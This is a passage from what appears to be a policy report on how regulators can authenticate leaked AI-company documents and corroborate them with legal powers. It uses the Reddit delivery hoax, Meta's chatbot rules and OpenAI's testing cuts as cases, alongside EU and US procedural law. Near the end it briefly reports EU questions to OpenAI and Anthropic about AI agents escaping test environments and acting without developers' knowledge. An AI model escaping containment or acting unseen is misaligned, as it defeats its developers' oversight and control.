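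Counting sources can mislead for the same reason. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, covers 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. The number of insiders behind them ranged from one to more than 30. The largest group reviewed conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. Thirty people who had all read the same memo would count as one source, but these reviewers can each describe what came up in their own work, so they amount to many.

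A final check is to ask the company whether the document is genuine. A confirmation settles the question, because companies rarely admit to embarrassing documents that are not theirs. A complaint that the document is out of context also amounts to a confirmation. A flat denial is weak evidence that the document is fake, since a company with something to hide would deny it too.

Out of fairness, reporters normally have to ask the developer whether a document is genuine. A regulator that asks informally gives the developer time to delete the test logs. It can instead send a formal request for information, and the developer can be punished for answering falsely.

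### The food-delivery hoax

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food-delivery company. According to the post, the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who would accept low pay. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views.

*Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the Reddit poster. The poster offered an employee badge, apparently from Uber Eats, with the name blurred. The next day he sent an 18-page technical paper describing the scoring system, with charts, formulas and a "Confidential" watermark on every page. Newton says the paper fooled him at first. When Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help explain it, the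 poster replied "Not really".

Newton then used Google's chatbot Gemini to check the badge for SynthID, a watermark that Google's image generator hides in its pictures. The check indicated that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye, and a few hours later he deleted his account on the messaging app Signal.

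The check that exposed the hoax therefore tested the source's access. Newton had read the paper without seeing that it was fake, and the author's refusal to give a name would have meant little without the forged badge, because real whistleblowers refuse too. The test worked partly by luck, since SynthID marks only images from Google's tools and a badge from another generator could have passed. Officials who copied the method would also need to run the detector privately to avoid exposing a real insider.

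Newton could have noticed other signs earlier. The author made spelling mistakes in his messages that did not appear in the post. The paper supported every accusation in the post, including some that had nothing to do with a scoring system. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company, whom Newton consulted afterwards, pointed out that companies write narrow reports on particular experiments and do not write down sinister plans.

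Other checks on the story were weaker. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them, and DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who thought such a practice acceptable (Pringle, 2026). The denials now look true, but they could not have settled the matter at the time. The Verge ran the post through several AI-detection tools and judged it "most likely AI-generated", according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. But detectors are a poor test of whether a whistleblower is genuine, because an honest employee might use a chatbot to disguise their writing style. Jones (2026) noted in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had already lent the claims credibility.

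Forged leaks long predate generative AI. Before the 2017 French presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign and mixed in fakes, which the real emails made more credible. An official who receives leaked files therefore can't test a few and trust the rest.

Newton writes that he would once have trusted such a paper largely because of the work it must have taken, but AI can now produce the report in minutes and the badge in seconds. Length and technical detail are now very weak evidence that a document is genuine. Fakes also take up investigators' time, including the AI Office's. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Platformer that chasing an invented story takes hours away from real leads.

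### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its rules for what the company's chatbots could say allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Someone applying the former engineer's reasoning about what companies put in writing would have wrongly judged this document a fake.

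Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, also shows that asking about a document can lead a company to change it. After Reuters sent its questions, Meta removed the passages about flirting with children, which it called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It left other passages that Reuters had asked about unchanged and declined to share the new version. Reuters already had a copy of the original, but a regulator that asked about a document it had only heard described might never see the original wording.

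Within a day, on 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley's office announced a Senate subcommittee investigation in *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025). AIWI records that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and that Meta overhauled its chatbot policies for teenagers. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, OpenAI, Google and four other chatbot makers to supply information about their products' effects on children, though only for a study, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025).

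The $942 million that New Mexico won from Meta in 2026 over children's safety, made up of a $375 million jury penalty and $567 million for remedies, does not appear to have resulted from the leak. The state had sued in December 2023, 20 months before the leak. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists claims about deceptive safety statements, recommendation algorithms, age checks and addictive design, and does not mention chatbots.

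The state did file internal messages about chatbots in January 2026, which it had obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. They included objections from Meta's safety staff to romantic chatbots with under-age characters. A Meta spokesman accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents", according to Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026). He disputed what the messages meant, and nobody had to argue about whether they were real.

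Meta settled the larger case on 26 August 2026, agreeing to pay a coalition of states about $17 billion. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the settlement, which concerns features of Instagram and Facebook that encourage compulsive use and still needed court approval at the time. Meta denies wrongdoing and is challenging the New Mexico judgments, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general called chatbots "a comparable concern", and Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected more pressure on chatbot developers. By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have penalised Meta for the leaked chatbot rules.

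### OpenAI's shorter safety tests

A leak may also consist only of what people say. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, as summarised in Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter and that its account covered outside groups as well as OpenAI's own staff. According to AIWI, testers also said that some tests used earlier versions of a model than the one the company released.

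With no document to authenticate, an official could only look for corroboration. In its entry, AIWI claims that the evaluator METR "corroborated" the story, but METR's own words support a narrower claim. In February 2025, METR wrote that it had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved during development) one week before release. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published five days after the newspaper's report, lists METR's testing time as 15 days, again on earlier checkpoints. The Decoder described the o3 evaluation as lasting three weeks, which matches OpenAI's figure if the company counted working days.

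This confirms that one outside evaluator had little time and did not test the final versions. It does not show how long OpenAI's own staff had, or that anyone used to have longer, which was the story's main point. Fifteen days is also longer than the headlines' "days" suggests. Outsiders can't tell how independent METR's statement is of the story, because the story's eight sources are anonymous and some may have worked for outside evaluators.

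OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the account when the newsletter Obsolete asked about it. A spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks.

No authority appears to have sanctioned OpenAI over the shorter tests, and it is hard to see which AI law the company could have broken. In April 2025, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied yet. Even now, a short test would break SB 53 only if the developer's framework had promised a longer or more thorough one. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but the accusations reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) are about dangerous medical advice and harmful conversations with vulnerable users.

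### How likely the memo is to be genuine

Officials can combine the results of several checks with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the memo is genuine, divided by the chance of seeing it if the memo is a forgery. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help determine whether the memo is genuine.

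Suppose that, in the AI Office's experience, three in five memos of this kind turn out to be genuine. Before any checks, the odds that a new memo is genuine are then 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The memo's layout and internal names match the developer's. If 90% of genuine memos would match, but only 30% of forgeries, the likelihood ratio is 3. An insider who was at the meeting then describes the same decision without having seen the memo. If an insider would come forward with that account 80% of the time when the memo is genuine and 10% of the time when it is forged, the ratio is 8.

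| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the memo is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Formats match | 3 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| An independent insider agrees | 8 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Or: an insider who saw only the same file agrees | About 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

The insider in the last row would give the same account whether the file was genuine or forged, so the account gives officials almost no evidence either way, even if the insider is completely honest.

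Officials may not know whether the other insider is independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the person only saw the file. If the memo is genuine, the person still agrees 80% of the time. If it is a forgery, the chance of agreement is halfway between 10% and 80%, which is 45%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.8, and the probability that the memo is genuine reaches only 89%. A few careful questions about how the person learned of the decision could help more than a third source.

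When forgery gets easier, a memo that passes the same checks is less likely to be genuine, for two reasons. If AI helps forgers match the developer's formats 60% of the time instead of 30%, the ratio for that check falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability that the memo is genuine after that check is 69% instead of 82%. Forgers may also send more fakes. If they send four times as many, the probability that a memo is genuine before any checks drops from 60% to 27%, and passing both of the original checks raises it only to 90%.

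Officials can multiply ratios in this way only if each check adds new information. A forger copying a genuine memo will get the layout, team names and job titles right, so these should count as one check.

The AI Office needs to know whether the developer broke the rules, and even a genuine memo may not show that. If the memo has a 97% chance of being genuine, and genuine memos of this kind show a breach 70% of the time, the chance of a breach is 0.97 × 0.70, or about 68%. This leaves out the small chance that the memo is a forgery and the developer skipped the tests anyway.

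The same calculation gave 57% before the independent insider came forward. If the developer admitted that the memo was genuine, the figure would rise only to 70%. Further work on the memo's authenticity can therefore add at most two percentage points, while the test logs could show whether anyone ran the tests.

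## Corroborating the leak with legal powers

The developer in the invented case holds the test logs that could confirm or refute the memo, and the AI Office has the legal power to demand them. Officials need far less evidence to make that demand than to impose a fine, so a memo that is probably genuine, from a source they can't name, gives them ample reason to ask for the company's records even though it would make a weak case on its own. If the records confirm the memo, the Office can rely on those instead and may never have to show the memo to anyone.

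New York's Attorney General took a similar route against ExxonMobil. In autumn 2015, InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times reported, partly from old company documents, how much Exxon's scientists had known about climate change decades earlier. The Attorney General subpoenaed the company within weeks and eventually received millions of pages. The state's 2018 lawsuit instead concerned what Exxon had told investors about how it accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, and the state lost at trial in 2019.

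### How much suspicion each power requires

The AI Office has one set of powers over developers of general-purpose models and another, in Article 75a of the AI Act, over certain AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot that runs on the developer's own model. The table lists both sets of powers alongside American subpoenas.

| Power | What it reaches | What the authority needs first |
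|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documents and answers about a general-purpose model | The information must be necessary to assess compliance |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The model itself | Insufficient answers under Article 91, or a large-scale risk to investigate |
| Interim measures against a model developer | For example, keeping a model off the market | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement |
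| Formal investigation (Article 75a) | Certain AI systems | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Inspection (Article 75a) | The company's premises in the EU | A stated subject and purpose, and a judge's approval where national law requires it |
| California subpoena | Documents and testimony | A lawful inquiry, a clear demand and reasonably relevant records |
| New York subpoena | Documents and testimony | The same, plus some factual basis |

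None of these thresholds requires proof that a leaked document is genuine. Interim measures come closest to requiring it, because the Commission must already be able to identify an apparent infringement.

Article 91 does not mention suspicion, so the Office could send a request without a tip. A developer that challenged the request in court might still persuade judges to examine the reasons for it. In *Cementos Portland Valderrivas* (2014), a Spanish cement maker complained that the Commission had demanded information arbitrarily. The General Court checked whether the Commission had sufficiently serious grounds to suspect a cartel, and found that it did. Officials who act on a leak should therefore write a dated note of their reasons, including how they checked the leaked material.

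Officials should also keep an exact record of what a source tells them, especially by telephone, since a call, unlike a written message, leaves no record of what was said unless someone makes one. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decisions to inspect the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché because its suspicions rested on conversations with suppliers that officials had not properly recorded. The duty to record those conversations came from competition rules, and no court has decided whether a similar duty applies under the AI Act.

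### Requests about a model

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation that the AI Act already requires model developers to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends a request.

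In its guidance on the powers that began in August, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fall short. That approach suits a developer that has misunderstood a rule better than one that may be hiding missing tests.

Officials should check the model's release date before they write. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models comply with the AI Act if those models were on the market before 2 August 2025. If the invented developer released its model in July 2025, the memo might not describe a breach yet, even if it is genuine.

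An Article 91 request goes to the developer, whose lawyers may write the answer. The Office can't use it to question the manager who signed the assessment or to demand records from the cloud company whose machines would have run the tests. But the Office can ask the developer for its cloud invoices, which are harder to fake than log files.

Requests for information also give the European Commission more time to impose a fine. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for model cases, the Commission has five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing breach. Each request restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten. The Commission can use its powers over model developers before it opens formal proceedings, so a developer may have to hand over records while the Office is still deciding whether it has a case.

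### Testing the model itself

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also evaluate a model without first sending a request, to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

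The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for much more access than a customer has. The Commission can require the source code, the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools for inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

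The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of their work. Otherwise, the developer could learn from logs of the evaluators' questions what the Office suspected, and perhaps what an insider had told it. The developer could also use the logs to train the model to pass those tests.

Independent evaluators may be hard to find because much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that build them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contract the expert had with a developer over at least the previous twelve months. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

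How useful an evaluation is depends on what the leak alleges.

| Leaked claim | What an evaluation can show |
|---|---|
| The model gives detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen | Whether the version tested does so |
| Users can easily get round the safeguards | Whether evaluators can |
| The published test scores are false | Whether the same tests now give similar scores |
| The company tested an earlier version than the one it released | Which version fits the scores better, if the earlier one still exists |
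| Nobody ran the tests before the sign-off | Almost nothing |
| The manager knew that nobody had run them | Nothing |

The memo in the invented case makes the last two claims, so an evaluation could support it only indirectly. Suppose the safety assessment reports that the model completed 12 of 200 dangerous tasks, but it completes 46 when the Office reruns them. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap between two honest runs. But the developer may have used different instructions or given the model fewer tools, and the Office would need the records of the original test to rule that out. A matching score would not clear the developer either, since someone who knew the previous model's results could have guessed the figure.

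### Inspections reach systems, not models

Competition officials who fear that a company will destroy evidence can arrive unannounced and copy its files. The AI Office has a similar power only over the AI systems covered by Article 75(1). These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus, added these powers as Article 75a. If the Office has reasonable grounds to suspect that a provider or deployer of such a system has broken the rules, it can open an investigation and must then notify the company. It can use its powers even before that. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers.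 They can also order the company to retain any data and documents they consider necessary.

Some countries require a judge to approve an inspection. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach, but may not demand information from its case file. This helps protect a source, because officials can describe their grounds without handing over the memo.

The AI Act's separate section on model developers contains nothing equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* page lists its articles, which cover monitoring, alerts from scientific experts, requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures. Article 89 lets the Office take "necessary actions" to monitor model developers, but judges would be unlikely to read such general words as a power to enter offices, given how seriously EU law treats searches. The duty to assess large-scale risks falls on the model developer, so in the invented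 case the Office can't inspect the company, interview the manager or order the company to keep its logs.

The maximum fine for false answers, by contrast, is higher for models than for systems. A model developer that misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to 3%, the same maximum as for the breach itself. For a system's provider, the maximum is 1%, or €100 million for the invented company. But the Office can also charge the provider up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply, or about €1.4 million a day for the invented company.

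If the invented developer also sells a chatbot built on its model, the Office could inspect the developer over the chatbot, but inspectors would need a genuine suspicion about the chatbot, and the memo concerns the model's safety assessment. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two inspections of the German railway company because officials had been briefed before an earlier one about a suspicion outside its stated purpose. Under *Dow Benelux* (1989), however, the Commission may open a new inquiry to check information in documents that inspectors find purely by chance.

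Many of the records may also be on servers in the United States. When Chinese-owned Nuctech resisted handing over emails stored in China after an inspection of its Polish and Dutch offices, the President of the General Court refused in 2024 to suspend the Commission's demand. That was an interim ruling under the EU's law on foreign subsidies, but it suggests that storing records abroad would not automatically put them beyond the reach of an inspection.

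### The search of X in Paris

Criminal prosecutors don't depend on the AI Act's powers. On 3 February 2026, French police and the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office searched the Paris offices of X, Elon Musk's social network. The day before, the *Washington Post* had published an account from more than half a dozen former employees of X and its sister company xAI, who had disclosed internal documents about the Grok chatbot. AIWI presents the search as a consequence of this leak.

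The dates make that link unlikely. The prosecutor opened the investigation in January 2025, after complaints about X's algorithms from a member of parliament and a senior official. It later grew to cover Grok's Holocaust denial and its sexual images of real people, both publicly visible on X. A search involving several police bodies takes longer than a day to prepare. The case was also already eight months old when xAI workers spoke to Business Insider in September 2025, though AIWI credits them with triggering a French criminal investigation. The leaks may have added to the pressure on prosecutors, but no public evidence shows they supplied the grounds for the search.

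AIWI describes the premises as xAI's, perhaps because xAI had bought X in March 2025.

### Subpoenas in California and New York

An American attorney general can demand sworn testimony from individuals, which the AI Office can't do in a case about an AI model. Under California's Government Code, the Attorney General can require documents, written answers and testimony before filing a lawsuit. State courts apply much the same test as the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which requires that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand not be too indefinite, and the records be reasonably relevant. The Court also accepted that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that nobody is breaking the law.

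New York requires slightly more. Its highest court held in *A'Hearn* (1969) that an investigator must show authority, relevance and "some basis for inquisitorial action". An anonymous memo whose details fit the company would very probably meet that test, and judges presume the Attorney General acts in good faith.

Many other states and the Federal Trade Commission use a nearly identical tool called a civil investigative demand. Massachusetts sent one to Exxon in 2016 after the same press reports that had prompted New York to act. Exxon argued that the investigation was a political pretext, but the state's highest court upheld the demand in 2018.

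California could also subpoena third parties, for example to get usage records from the developer's cloud company or to question a former employee under oath. If the records showed no computing on the days when the tests supposedly ran, the developer would find that hard to explain.

Companies can resist subpoenas, however. In New York, ignoring one from the Attorney General's office may at first cost a company no more than $50 plus damages, and it faces serious pressure only once a judge orders it to comply. When Donald Trump did not comply with such an order in 2022, the judge held him in contempt and fined him $10,000 a day, for a total of $110,000. California's Attorney General must also ask a court to enforce a subpoena. The state has sued OpenAI, which it says gave little information in response to its subpoenas, and can now use discovery under a judge's supervision.

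### What to ask for, and in what order

The most urgent task is to preserve the records. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. Inspectors were on site to notice the deletion, but officials who request records by letter from Brussels probably wouldn't find out.

An American authority can send the company a letter telling it to preserve specified records. Companies usually have to keep relevant records once they can foresee a lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't foresee one. California also makes it a crime to knowingly destroy evidence that is about to be used in an official inquiry.

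The AI Office can order a system's provider to retain data, but it has no equivalent power for a model. It could instead start with a small request that the developer can answer within days, asking for a list of every test run behind its safety assessments, with the date, the model version and the hash of each log file. If the Office later obtained the logs, it could use the hashes to check whether they had been changed. A developer that deleted logs after receiving the request would risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

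The next request should ask for classes of records, such as all test logs and all correspondence about signing off assessments over a year, rather than the leaked page. This may produce the company's own copy of the memo, which would settle any dispute about authenticity and let the Office use it without relying on the source's copy.

The leaked memo then serves as a check on the reply. If the developer hands over the year's sign-off correspondence and the memo is missing, someone may have withheld or deleted it. The memo may also be a forgery, so its absence justifies more questions but does not yet prove that the answer was false.

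Under paragraph 83 of *Dalmine*, the Office doesn't have to reveal any of this while it investigates. The Court of Justice dismissed Dalmine's appeal in 2007. The developer sees the evidence later, when the Commission sends its preliminary findings.

But officials must explain in some detail why they are asking. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for information from a German cement maker because it described the suspected infringement too briefly and generically for an investigation that was already well advanced. Early in an investigation, a request "to assess compliance with the duty to evaluate models" should be specific enough, but after a year of correspondence judges would probably expect more.

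Sending similar requests to several developers would help hide the source. Every developer of the most capable models has the same duty to test them, so the Office can justify asking each for a list of test runs. It can then request full logs from three or four companies, including the one in the memo. The extra requests take staff time, but a list is quick to read, and the other developers' lists would show officials what a normal one looks like.

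A false answer can be easier to prove than the original breach. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during its review of the WhatsApp takeover. Facebook had said it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, but the Commission found that its staff had known in 2014 that this was technically possible. The Commission did not have to show that the takeover had harmed anyone. If the invented developer wrote that it had run its tests and the logs showed otherwise, the Commission could punish it for the false answer even if lawyers were still arguing about whether the AI Act had required those tests.

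### Questions a company need not answer

A company can't withhold documents on the ground that they incriminate it. In *Orkem* (1989), a French chemicals company objected to the Commission's questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to supply documents and facts, even if these help to prove an infringement, but may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting one. The court annulled the questions that sought such admissions, including some about the purpose of the company's actions. The case concerned competition law, but the ruling rests on general rights of defence, so the same limit very likely applies to Article 91.

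The AI Office could therefore ask when each test ran, who ran it and where the results are. It should not ask "Why did you approve the assessment without running the tests?", because any direct answer would concede the breach. "Did you run the tests?" is a borderline question because it is factual, but answering "no" would come close to an admission. Officials can avoid a dispute over that question by asking for the list of test runs, which would reveal any missing test without requiring anyone to admit it.

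Individuals have stronger protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent when their answers could expose them to a penalty of a criminal nature. A manager questioned by an inspector about a chatbot may therefore be able to stay silent if national law could punish the manager personally. Similarly, under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the employee who keeps a company's records can't withhold them by invoking the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but the manager could invoke it when asked to testify about the sign-off.

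### The Commission's first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, so Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first letters is too late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*). The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model.

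The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them.

The follow-up was narrower. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had escaped their test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She said the questions had gone out the previous Friday, which would be 6 November, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources date the Commission's approach to October, so there may have been two rounds.

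Both companies have replied, and a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that officials were assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings, which would not mean that it had found a breach. The Commission would face a legal dispute about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, but some lawyers disagree.

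These inquiries do not test how the Office would handle a whistleblower's evidence. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the July incidents before making them public. But Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. A developer's honest report can therefore be incomplete, which is another reason to ask for logs as well as explanations.

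### Following up the memo

In the invented case, officials would first confirm that the model came out after 2 August 2025 and write down why they suspect a breach. They would then ask each of the ten or so leading developers for its list of test runs and hashes, perhaps within ten working days.

The reply should change their view a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer's list will contain no record of the tests if it broke the rules, and only a 5% chance if it didn't, because companies occasionally lose logs. The absence of any record then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of a violation. If the list does show the tests, dated before the sign-off, the ratio is about 0.1 rather than zero, because a developer that broke the rules might have invented the entries.

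| Evidence about the memo | Chance of a breach before the reply | If the list shows no tests | If the list shows the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats match | 57% | 96% | 12% |
| Formats match and an independent insider agrees | 68% | 97% | 18% |

The independent insider makes almost no difference once the list shows no tests. If officials can do only one, they should send the request rather than spend a month looking for that insider.

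If the list shows the tests, the Office should ask for the logs themselves and the cloud invoices for the same days. It should also ask the source whether the memo could have been about an earlier draft of the assessment. If the logs match their hashes and the invoices show the computing used for the tests, the memo's author was probably mistaken, and the Office can close the matter without the developer learning of the memo.

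If the list shows no tests, officials would ask for the sign-off correspondence. If the developer produced the memo, the Office would have its own copy from the company's files. If the developer left out only the memo, the Office could try to prove that the reply was incomplete, but it would have to show the developer the leaked copy, which the developer might trace to one of the four people who received it.

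## Proving the breach and showing the developer the case

Suppose the developer in the invented case sends its list of test runs, and the list shows no tests before the sign-off. Officials at the AI Office can now estimate the chance of a breach at about 97%, but the Commission can't fine a company based on that figure. It has to prove each element of the breach with evidence that the developer has had a chance to answer. The standard of proof depends on the sanction and on whether the case is in Brussels or in an American court.

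### How convincing the evidence must be

The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, under which the state wins if its account is more likely true than not. California's Evidence Code makes this the default, and a state appeal court applied it to penalties under the Unfair Competition Law in *People v. First Federal Credit Corp.* (2002). SB 53 does not require intent or negligence when a developer breaks its own published framework, so California would need to show only that the framework promised the tests and that the developer probably did not run them.

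The 57% chance of a breach that officials calculated before the independent insider came forward would not win a trial, though it might seem to meet that standard. The calculation started from the officials' experience that three in five such memos are genuine, but a court would decide on the witnesses and records in this case, not on other companies' memos. The Evidence Code also lets jurors distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger, such as a developer that had the logs but offered only a manager's recollection.

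EU courts state their standard of proof in words, not as a percentage. In the steel tubes case *JFE Engineering* (2004, on BAILII), the Court of First Instance required "sufficiently precise and consistent evidence to support the firm conviction" that the infringement took place. The company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt, because the presumption of innocence applies in competition cases that can end in a fine. The same standard very probably applies under the AI Act, because although its ceiling for model developers is lower (3% of worldwide turnover, against 10% in competition cases), a fine can still run to hundreds of millions of euros.

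The court did not require every piece of evidence to meet this standard on every point, as long as the evidence as a whole did. It also accepted that the Commission often investigates years after the event, with companies that don't cooperate. Once the Commission had proved that a market-sharing agreement existed, it did not have to prove exactly how the agreement worked.

Fines under the AI Act also require intent or negligence. EU competition law uses the same words, and the courts have made the condition fairly easy to meet. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company meets it if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, even if it did not know that it was breaking the law. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), the court held that an act by someone authorised to act for the company is enough, even if the company's directors knew nothing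 about it.

If judges apply these rules to the AI Act, the manager's sign-off would count as the developer's own act. A manager who knew nobody had run the tests acted intentionally, and one who signed without looking at the results was at least negligent.

### What a contested or anonymous item can prove

The steel tubes case depended on a written statement by Mr Verluca, who headed a subsidiary of the French producer Vallourec and had attended the cartel's meetings. He described an agreement under which European and Japanese producers stayed out of each other's home markets. Four Japanese producers denied there was such an agreement. In *JFE Engineering*, the court held that if one accused company admits a cartel and several others dispute the admission, the Commission needs other evidence to prove the case against them.

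Because Verluca's statement was so reliable, however, the supporting evidence could be less precise and less detailed than usual. Once that evidence had confirmed the agreement's existence and some of its features, the statement alone could prove the rest. Some of the supporting evidence was internal Vallourec notes from 1990, which mentioned the cartel's "Fundamentals" without explaining them and were vague about which products they covered. The court accepted the notes because a document can confirm part of an account without covering all of it, provided it does not plainly contradict the rest.

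An anonymous document can prove less. As the section on admissibility explained, the Commission could use the "sharing key" document without naming its informant. The German producer Mannesmann objected that it could not check the authenticity of a paper from an unknown source. The Court of Justice rejected the objection in *Salzgitter Mannesmann GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), but only because the lower court had used the document as supporting evidence. The lower court had recognised that anonymous evidence cannot establish an infringement by itself, and had held that this document was less credible because nobody could verify its origin.

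The sharing key still counted because its details matched other evidence. It gave European producers 20% of the Middle East market and nothing in the Far East or Latin America. A Vallourec report of a meeting recorded that the company had to stay out of the Far East and South America and accept part of a 20% share in the Middle East. An informant who had never seen that report would have struggled to invent a table that agreed with it.

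Under the *Cement* judgment of 2000, which the court applied in *JFE Engineering*, the Commission may prove an infringement with a single document if nobody can seriously doubt its value and it clearly shows the breach. A memo that the developer hands over from its own files could therefore in principle prove that nobody ran the tests, but the same page from an anonymous sender could not. The invented case also has a second anonymous insider, but no court appears to have decided whether two anonymous items can together prove a breach.

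### Whose words carry most weight

Judges give more weight to a statement that harms the person or company making it. Verluca spoke for a company under investigation, had a professional duty to protect its interests, and answered in writing. Vallourec later received a 40% reduction in its fine, and the Japanese producers argued that he had admitted one cartel to distract from a worse one. The court found this implausible, because Vallourec would have risked losing most of that reduction if the Commission had discovered the truth.

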